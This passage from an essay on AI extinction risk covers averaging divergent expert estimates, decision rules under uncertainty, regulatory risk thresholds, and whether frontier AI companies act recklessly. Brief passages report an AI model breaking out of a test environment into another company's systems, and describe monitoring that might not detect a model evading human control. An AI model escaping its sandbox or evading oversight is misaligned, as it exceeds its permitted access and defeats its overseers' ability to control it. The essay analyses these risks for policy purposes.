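A reader, Aryeh Englander, made a more damaging objection in the comments on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's blog. If nobody can estimate the risk, Englander argued, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but thinks the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

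In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient to AI disasters and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Resilience is useful across a wide range of probabilities, but much less useful against a danger that would kill everyone at once, because nobody would be left to recover.

Their argument succeeds against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A government or developer still has to decide whether to proceed. Anyone who lets a project go ahead because the numbers are unreliable has acted as though the risk were small enough.

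### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a project would add about fifteen months to everyone's life if it succeeded. For people with another 40 years to live, the break-even probability is 3%. Two equally trustworthy experts have studied the project with equal care. One puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and the other at 20%.

If the sceptical expert is right, going ahead adds an average of fourteen months to each person's life expectancy. If the worried expert is right, it takes away seven years. An obvious way to combine their views is the arithmetic mean:

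½ × 0.1% + ½ × 20% = 10.05%.

This is more than three times the break-even probability, so the project should stop. But many forecasters prefer to average the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The geometric mean of the odds is

√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63,

or a probability of about 1.6%. That is roughly half the break-even probability, so the project should go ahead. The two experts and their evidence are the same in both calculations, and only the method of averaging has changed. The institute's 22 participants present almost the same problem. Their two medians of 20% and 0.12% average to 10.1% by one method and 1.7% by the other.

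Each method has an awkward feature. The sceptic can hardly affect the arithmetic mean. If she lowered her estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the average would still be 10%. The geometric mean lets her almost override everyone else. The same change would lower it to about one in 63,000, and an estimate of exactly zero would make it zero, whatever the other estimates were.

The geometric mean of odds has a technical advantage over the arithmetic mean of probabilities. If new evidence doubles both experts' odds, it also doubles the geometric mean, so people get the same result whether they average before or after learning the evidence. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, an essay on combining uncertain estimates, its author defended the geometric mean of odds as a sound default but accepted that there was a reasonable case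 for simple means.

The choice should depend on why the experts disagree. If they are interpreting the same unclear evidence and each estimate is partly error, a sensible guess is a figure somewhere between the two on a scale of odds. But if they hold rival theories and one of them is right, a person who gives each theory a 50% chance must use the arithmetic mean of the two estimates. This follows from the same rule of probability that Ord and colleagues used to allow for a flawed safety report. The dispute over AI looks more like a disagreement between rival theories. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few people changed their minds during the tournament, and that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to different views of how the world works. If so, the arithmetic mean is the better guide, and the project should stop.

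### Deciding without a single probability

Some decision theorists think averaging hides the important fact that nobody knows the probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one containing 50 red and 50 black balls and the other containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the other urn can explain this. If it were below 50%, they should prefer to bet on black from that urn, and if it were above 50%, on red.

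One alternative is to consider the whole set of plausible probabilities and call a choice clearly right only if it is best under every one of them. For the fifteen-month project, going ahead is better at 0.1% and refusing is better at 20%, so neither choice is clearly right and both are permissible. This rule may be acceptable for a person who gambles with his own life, but it is less satisfactory when the gamble exposes eight billion others, because a developer could always say that he had chosen a permitted option.

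Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Going ahead could cause extinction, whereas refusing would at worst leave people living and dying as they do now, if nothing else threatens humanity. Maximin therefore rules out the project, and would do so even if both experts put the risk at one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live this way. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull local job or a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin, he would have to take the dull job because the flight to Chicago might crash.

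A milder version of maximin compares expected values instead of outcomes, using the most pessimistic plausible probability for each option. It would stop the project because of the 20% estimate, but it would allow the flight, since nobody seriously thinks that one flight in five crashes. Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, suggested mixing the worst case with the best. If people give the worried expert's estimate a weight of *w* and the sceptic's a weight of 1 − *w*, the project is worth doing when

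20% × *w* + 0.1% × (1 − *w*) < 3%,

which means that *w* must be below about 15%. This doesn't reveal the right weight, but it does show what a supporter of the project has to believe. Anyone who would go ahead must give the worried expert less than about a sixth of the weight they give the sceptic.

### Precaution against acting and against waiting

Precautionary principles apply similar ideas to public policy. They generally hold that people should guard against a serious danger even before science has established how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of this principle is paralysing, because both acting and not acting carry risks. A regulator who delays a new drug to guard against side effects leaves patients exposed to the disease. Similarly, launching superintelligence might end humanity, but refusing to build it might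 leave people defenceless against an engineered plague. A principle that forbids anything that might lead to catastrophe would forbid both choices.

Sunstein still accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also defended a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he would use maximin only when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose differently. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

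The fifteen-month project probably meets these conditions, since most people with decades ahead of them would not regard another fifteen months as vital. A cure for most disease might not, because people who are dying now care greatly about it, and Gardiner's principle would then not apply. The principle is therefore most useful against gambles for modest benefits, which people would ordinarily reject anyway, and least useful when the promised benefit is enormous.

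Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Anyone who appeals to the principle has to state how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution should follow. The principle must also be applied consistently, which means that the same version must not forbid the precaution itself. A version that forbids a launch because it could conceivably cause extinction fails this test, because delaying the launch could conceivably cause extinction too. A version that requires a credible mechanism and serious expert concern might forbid the launch but allow a two-year delay, as long as nobody can show that the delay carries a comparable danger. Steel also requires efficiency, so a short delay is better than a permanent ban if it gives the same protection.

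The table shows how the rules apply to the fifteen-month project, assuming that waiting carries no risk of extinction.

| Rule | Figure that decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Average loss of 2.9 years | Stop |
| Geometric mean of odds | Average gain of 7 months | Go ahead |
| Set of probabilities | Anything from a 7-year loss to a 14-month gain | Either is permissible |
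| Maximin with expected values | 7-year loss | Stop |
| Hurwicz's mixture | Weight on the 20% estimate | Stop if the weight is above 15% |
| Gardiner's principle | None needed | Stop, if fifteen months matter little |

Most of these rules would stop the project, but that isn't a majority vote, since several of them were designed to be cautious.

### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence cannot show whether a risk is above or below 3%, the result may depend on who has to prove their case. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want restrictions. They argue that a liberal state should not limit anyone's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that anyone who uses a high estimate to justify such limits must defend it.

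They are right that governments need good reasons to stop people doing what they want. But their principle also counts against the developer. His belief that the risk is only 0.1% is controversial too, and reasonable people reject it. If he acts on it, he limits other people's freedom far more drastically than a licensing rule would limit his, because they can't opt out of the danger. Someone who wants to expose others to a serious risk normally owes them a justification, and it isn't enough to say that nobody has proved the danger.

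The two burdens can coexist because they apply to different questions. A prosecutor who wants to imprison the developer has to prove recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt, and deep uncertainty makes that very hard. A legislature needs less certainty to require tests or a delay. Morally, once critics have offered a credible way for the disaster to happen, the developer should proceed only if he can show that the risk is low enough, with evidence that would persuade informed people who have no stake in the project. He can't be required to prove that the risk is zero, since nobody could prove that even about crossing a street.

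He could also look for more evidence before deciding. Suppose a year of research would reveal which of the two experts is right. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean would abandon the project without this research. The research gives him a 50% chance of being able to approve the project safely and gain fourteen months for everyone, so it is worth an average of seven months per person.

Someone who uses the geometric mean would otherwise go ahead. His overall estimate of 1.6% amounts to a 7% chance that the worried expert is right. If the expert is right, the research would save everyone an average of seven years, so its expected benefit is about 7% of seven years, or six months per person. The loss from waiting would be far smaller, an average of three and a half days per person, because at present death rates about 0.78% of people would die during the year and miss their extra fifteen months.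 Even if the research had only a one-in-fifty chance of settling the question, it would be worth the delay.

The two methods of averaging therefore give different answers about whether to launch the project today, but under both, it is better to find out more first. A developer who knows that serious people put the risk at 20%, could easily investigate and launches anyway has taken an unjustifiable risk, even if the danger later turns out to have been 0.1%. He can be aware of that risk without a settled estimate of his own, if he knows it might be very large and chooses not to check.

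However, research helps with the decision only if its results could change it. If the project offered everyone 1,400 years of life, the break-even probability would be 97%, and on that calculation both experts would support going ahead. Research could still make the technology safer, but showing which expert was right would not change the decision. Some disagreements may also persist however much research is done, as the tournament suggests, although its participants were debating the risk, not running experiments on the technology. If a year of serious research left the estimates at 0.1% and 20%, the developer would still owe the people he endangered a reason for trusting the lower figure.

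## What limits do laws and regulators set on catastrophic risk?

Safety regulators usually have to act before anyone is hurt and before experts agree on the odds. Much like courts applying the words "substantial and unjustifiable", they need to decide whether a risk must reach a minimum probability before the law intervenes, and whether benefits can excuse it.

### Benzene and leaded petrol

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the permitted level of benzene in the air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene is an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. OSHA knew of no safe level, so it chose the lowest one it thought industry could achieve.

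The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. No opinion won a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the old limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens left the agency to decide about risks in between.

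His water example looks less trivial when the risk is added up across the population. If each of the 230 million Americans alive in 1980 had drunk one glass a day at those odds, about 84 of them would have died every year. A 1% chance of killing everyone would be significant even without adding up the deaths, because each person's risk would be ten times the one in a thousand in his other example. With a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would fall between the risks in his two examples.

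This minimum protects businesses from regulators, much as a minimum in criminal law would protect defendants from prosecutors. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, however, the U.S. Supreme Court held that once OSHA has found a significant risk, it can require whatever protection is feasible without comparing costs with benefits.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had taken a more flexible view of probability. Congress had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the agency had ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol. Manufacturers objected that it had not proved that lead from exhausts was harming anyone. Judge J. Skelly Wright ruled that the EPA could act on a significant risk before the harm happened. He wrote that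 the public may be endangered "by a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as by a greater risk of a lesser one.

The Colorado judges later reasoned the same way about Nathan Hall. If doubling the harm always halves the required probability, only expected harm matters. A regulator who could act on a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people could then also act on a one-in-800-million chance of killing eight billion, because both mean ten expected deaths. Wright did not go that far. In a footnote, he confined the principle to "reasonable limits" and cited an earlier case in which his court had let nuclear regulators give only minimal attention to a devastating reactor accident because it was so unlikely.

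### One in 5,000 a year

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), normally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable. It treats a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may run a risk only if they have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The HSE first explained this approach in a paper on nuclear power stations and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

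Suppose a refinery has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. That is 0.005 expected deaths a year, or £10,000 a year if each life is valued at £2 million. Learned Hand's test would not require the refinery to install a safety system that removed the danger for £15,000 a year, but British law probably would, because £15,000 is not grossly more than £10,000. British law in effect uses Simons's multiplier, *n*, and sets it well above 1.

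HSE also proposed a limit for disasters. It would regard an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of one was above one in 5,000 a year. Nothing in that limit distinguishes 50 deaths from eight billion, but one can extend it by letting the permitted probability fall in proportion to the number killed:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1/800,000,000,000,

or one in 800 billion a year. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is about one in 20,000 a year, which is 40 million times higher. If the permitted probability fell with the square of the number killed, because people fear large disasters more than in proportion, the limit would be about one in 10²⁰.

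HSE intended its limit only for a single industrial site, such as a refinery. Engineers can estimate the chance of a leak or fire there from the record of similar equipment, and people elsewhere can learn from an accident. No one could show that a new technology met a limit of one in 800 billion, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger.

The extended limit would also forbid some precautions. Suppose a defence system could remove the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids, which is roughly one in a billion, but had a one-in-100-billion chance each year of steering an asteroid into the Earth by mistake. Building it would cut the total risk by 99%, but the risk it introduced would be eight times the limit.

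Still, HSE's upper limit on risk is a useful idea that is missing from the dispute over the word "substantial". HSE rules out risks above that limit, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. A society could set such a maximum for extinction risks even if it rejected any minimum.

### Ecocide and postericide

Campaigners want to add ecocide, a crime that would cover acts creating very large dangers to the environment, to the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. A panel of lawyers published a definition in 2021. Stop Ecocide's *An historic moment* (2021) reports that the panel defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be "clearly excessive"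 in relation to the expected social and economic benefits.

The treaty usually requires a person to know that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. According to JURIST's *The Proposed Definition of "Ecocide"* (2021), the panel thought this standard too restrictive and chose recklessness instead, so that people could be guilty of creating a danger even if harm was not certain to follow.

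For a wanton act, the definition sets two tests, as the Model Penal Code does on the threshold reading. There must be a substantial likelihood of damage, and the damage must be clearly excessive relative to the benefits. As worded, the second test compares the benefits with the damage itself, not with the damage multiplied by its probability. If someone took a 1% chance of destroying most life on Earth to cure most disease, a court might easily find the damage clearly excessive. The case would then depend on whether 1% was a "substantial likelihood", for which the panel gave no figure. For an unlawful act, the court would not weigh benefits. A critic writing for the ICC Forum considers the definition far too vague for criminal law because its key terms have no objective boundaries.

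The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposes a crime aimed more directly at extinction. *Postericide* would be intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is "fit to bring about near human extinction". Prosecutors could act before a disaster because the crime would not require any deaths. "Fit to" refers to what the conduct could cause and sets no minimum probability, so much would depend on how judges interpreted "reckless". The requirement that the conduct be systematic might exclude a single dangerous experiment.

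### AI laws in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

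The Act doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". It also treats everything above 50 casualties alike, so a risk of extinction brings no heavier duties than a risk of a large industrial accident. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They may not make materially false statements about those risks. But the Act sets no maximum risk and gives officials no test for weighing risks against benefits, so a company could openly adopt a framework that tolerated a 5% chance of catastrophe and still comply.

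New York's original RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, was stricter. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had reason to consider benefits when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable". But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have been liable only if harm was a "probable consequence" of their activities. The Australian cases on recklessness suggest that "probable" could have excluded liability for a 1% risk of killing everyone.

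The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that technology companies pressed for changes to New York's RAISE Act and that the governor softened the legislators' approach. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that large developers will have to publish risk frameworks and follow them, and that a new state office will be able to make further rules. These provisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

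European rules come closer to limiting the risk itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to comply. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it agrees to release a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company estimates how likely and severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable and adds safeguards if it is not.

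The company also decides what "acceptable" means. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it has to choose its criteria in advance, sort risks into tiers and leave a safety margin in case tests are flawed or people get round the safeguards. Choosing the criteria early makes it harder to relax them when a valuable model is ready for release. But two companies could follow the code faithfully and accept very different chances of disaster.

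### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) responds to the Californian and European rules. The company considers "the scale and probability of harm" and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it gives no figure for those levels. The framework's tiers mostly describe what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is. In the highest tier for loss of control, for example, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, although loss of control is the danger most relevant to extinction.

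OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level of capability because it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that it had. This cautious rule puts the burden of proof on the company, but it works only if staff suspect that a model might be dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated what one model could do and so was not monitoring it when it broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

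OpenAI has since required closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Under a British-style duty, it could drop this precaution only if it showed that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the danger. OpenAI's own standard, that safeguards should be "proportionate to the level of risk", is weaker.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any advanced training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk from an activity. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

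In November, OpenAI published a second document, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model and its safeguards must now pass a review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

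Other companies' commitments vary widely in quality. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its comparatively established safety framework, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Figures and benefits

| Rule or proposal | Probability required or allowed | Can benefits justify the risk? |
|---|---|---|
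| US workplace law | "Significant risk", with examples but no fixed figure | No, but protection must be feasible |
| *Ethyl* | Falls as the harm grows, no figure | Not considered in deciding whether there is a danger |
| HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths | One in 5,000 a year | Above the limit, only exceptionally |
| Ecocide | "Substantial likelihood", no figure | Yes, unless the act is unlawful |
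| Postericide | No figure | Presumably, in deciding whether the conduct was reckless |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material" in SB 53, no figure | No test for weighing them |
| EU code | The company sets its own criteria | Not part of the test for acceptable risk |
| OpenAI's governance framework | "Acceptable levels", no figure | Not part of the test for acceptable risk |

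Without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company that calls a risk acceptable would tolerate a chance of one in a million or one in a hundred. British nuclear engineers can argue that a reactor meets HSE's limits, and critics can check their argument. An AI company could write an equally careful safety case without disclosing how much risk it was willing to impose.

The best reason not to set a numerical limit is that nobody can measure the risk, so a company could meet almost any limit by choosing favourable assumptions. But a figure would commit the company to a view that the public could reject. Society could agree on a limit for AI in advance, as Kent wanted for physics experiments, even if no one could verify the result exactly.

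A test for acceptable risk that leaves out benefits may be less strict than it seems. A developer can't formally excuse a dangerous model by pointing to the diseases it might cure, but the people who decide what risk is acceptable know what the model could earn and what good it might do. They may allow for those benefits when they set the limit, without having to disclose how much weight they gave them.

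## How does the test apply to a company building frontier AI?

AI companies don't publish how much risk they are willing to impose, but some of their leaders and staff have said how large they think the danger is. We can use those statements to ask whether a company building the most capable models is morally reckless, though a court might answer differently.

### What leaders and staff believe

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his announcement, reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had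 but believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in a reply to Coxon, writing that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his caveat that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

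Chief executives had given figures before. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei's phrase could include disasters that most people survive. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) complains that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

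Other experts consider the danger negligible. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the probability below 0.01%, lower than that of extinction by asteroid, according to the JLW Newsletter (2026). A 0.01% chance would still amount to 800,000 expected deaths. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent at all, but condemns developers who believe they can and keep building them. If he is right about the technology, those developers resemble the law professor who took his children to Tel Aviv, falsely believing that he was endangering them.

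Critics also suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested (*Scoop*, 2026). This is good evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast. But a company's leaders can hardly claim to be unaware of a danger that their own senior staff discuss in public. A leader who sincerely agrees with LeCun is like the project director who put the risk at 0.1% when informed observers put it at 5%.

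### Which act is on trial?

Hubinger's 10% covers ten years of progress by every developer, so it is not the risk of releasing one product. Suppose a company releases eighteen models, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and then trains two superintelligent ones, each with a 5% chance. The risk from the whole programme is

1 − 0.999999¹⁸ × 0.95² ≈ 9.8%,

and the first eighteen models contribute less than 0.002 percentage points of it. Someone who calls the company's latest release safe and someone who calls the company reckless may therefore agree about every number.

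Most products become dangerous only at release, but an AI system that can break out of its test environment is dangerous earlier, as OpenAI found in 2026. The decision to train such a system may therefore matter more than the decision to sell it. Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind", where RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

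In *Hall*, the Colorado judges warned against describing an act so broadly that it looks harmless. Describing an AI company's conduct too narrowly can also make it look harmless. Each release may look safe, but it pays for the next model and helps researchers build it. If a company's leaders are aiming at superintelligence, the whole programme is the right thing to judge, because they have chosen that goal as well as the next release.

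The company could still stop, which lowers the risk of the programme. If the final training runs would end in catastrophe one time in ten, but the company would notice the danger and stop in four out of five of those cases, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. How much credit the company deserves for this depends on whether it really would stop. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. But Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work, even though Zarkesh left the company partly because he doubted that it was good for the world. These steps show that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety, though giving up the race would be a far larger one.

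### "Someone else would build it"

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining a company whose technology he thought had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He did not believe that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, or that medical and economic benefits currently justified the risk. Unlike Bostrom, he thought this was probably true even for someone who cared only about people now alive, because those people would do better to wait a few years for safer methods. In his view, the "only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop superintelligence anyway.

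Suppose the total risk of extinction is 20% with a careful company in the race. If the risk would be 19% without the company, the company adds one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. If the risk would be 21% without it, the company prevents the same number of expected deaths.

The chance that the company itself causes the disaster is different from both figures. If four companies contribute equally to the 20%, that chance is about 5% for each. A careful company could therefore have a 5% chance of killing everyone and still make everyone safer. Suppose a gunman is about to play Russian roulette on a captive with two cartridges in a six-chambered revolver. A bystander persuades him to hand over the gun by agreeing to remove just one cartridge and pull the trigger himself. The captive's chance of death falls from a third to a sixth. Few people would call the bystander reckless if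 he had no other way to help. People would judge him differently if somebody was paying him, or if he could have called the police.

Soares makes a similar point about AI. He is not sure whether being able to build it more safely than the competition makes it moral to do so, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

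The argument that rivals would build superintelligence anyway also reduces the benefits a company can claim, because those rivals would deliver most of the cures too. A company that adds one percentage point of risk shortens the average person's expected life by at least 0.01 × 40 years, or nearly five months. It has to make up for that with benefits its rivals would not have produced.

### Doubts about the 21%

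A company that says the risk would be 21% without it is estimating a small difference between two very uncertain numbers. Suppose its staff think it 60% likely that the company removes one point of risk and 40% likely that it adds two. On average it then adds

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 points,

or 16 million expected deaths, although it probably does some good. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is beneficial on balance, partly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and he notes that a fair comparison must consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

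The people making the estimate also have reasons to prefer one answer. Zarkesh argues that because Anthropic justifies pushing ahead by distrusting its competitors, it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. He did not realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. Money may also matter. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith acknowledges his shares would create a conflict of interest, which he accepts for now. In the same thread, an Anthropic employee says his equity hardly affects his decisions, and a reader replies that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

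Every company in the race can make the same argument, and they can't all be the most careful. Even if each is right that its own departure would change the risk by only one percentage point, together they create the whole 20% risk. Carlsmith discusses the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody competed. He doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down alone, because some rivals appear determined to continue regardless, but he thinks the company should be ready to join an effort to stop everyone.

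His reply is reasonable if the rivals really are determined, but their behaviour may be open to change. Coxon thought that recent accidents had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's decision to publish a closely guarded measure of its models' progress an "olive branch", and worries that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has held back cooperation.

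Finally, joining the race may speed it up. Zarkesh recounts that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and now considers it desirable to push forward. He believes the company has put pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same. Suppose a careful company lowers the risk at a given date from 21% to 20% but causes everyone to reach superintelligence a year earlier. If another year of safety research would have cut the rivals' risk by a tenth, the risk without the company would have been 0.9 × 21%, or about 19%. The company would then have raised the risk despite being safer than its rivals.

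The best point on the other side, made in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), is that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The same essay expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month, which the company might use for safety research before taking the last steps.

### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called on people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies (Bengio 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, because he thinks none of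 them is prepared to build such systems safely. He also admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue his research.

Bengio has an interest here too, since he is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit AI laboratory he founded. Joe Benton took another option, leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

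Carlsmith does not treat the company's overall effect as decisive for an employee, because a safety researcher might reduce the danger even at a company that increases it. Holden Karnofsky, quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's post, would refuse to continue if he saw concrete signs that a very powerful AI was malign. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh and carry on. He was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's policy.

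OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a much stricter standard. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he told the UN Security Council on 23 September that a catastrophic risk of 10%, 1% or 0.1% would be unacceptable. He said the industry must not use great benefits to justify too much risk, or let competition rush its decisions, and that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Bengio, too, wrote that no level of risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this would forbid LawZero's work as well, because nobody can prove that a risk is zero. If Altman meant that the limit is somewhere below 0.1%, OpenAI can continue towards superintelligence only if it has good evidence that its programme's risk is below that limit, whatever its competitors do.

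### From 10% to one in a million

If the risk is the chance that a company's own programme kills everyone, then what its rivals would do counts among the company's reasons for going ahead, because it does not make the programme itself less dangerous.

The table uses the break-even formula. Its last column shows how long people alive today should be willing to wait if waiting removed the risk completely. This assumes that success would let them live 1,400 years and that people keep dying at the present rate.

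| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Fixed 5% minimum | Extra life needed to break even | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | Substantial | 4.4 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 80 million | Not substantial | 5 months | 17 months |
| 0.1% | 8 million | Not substantial | 15 days | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | Not substantial | 21 minutes | 75 minutes |

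If the minimum probability falls as the harm grows, the first three risks are almost certainly substantial, and so is the fourth if the number of victims counts. On the balancing reading, the answer depends on the reasons for taking the risk.

A 10% risk of catastrophe is substantial on every reading. People now alive could still gain overall if the technology gave them very long lives, but they would gain even more by waiting several years if research made it much safer. A company therefore has to show either that research would reduce the risk very little or that rivals would not wait.

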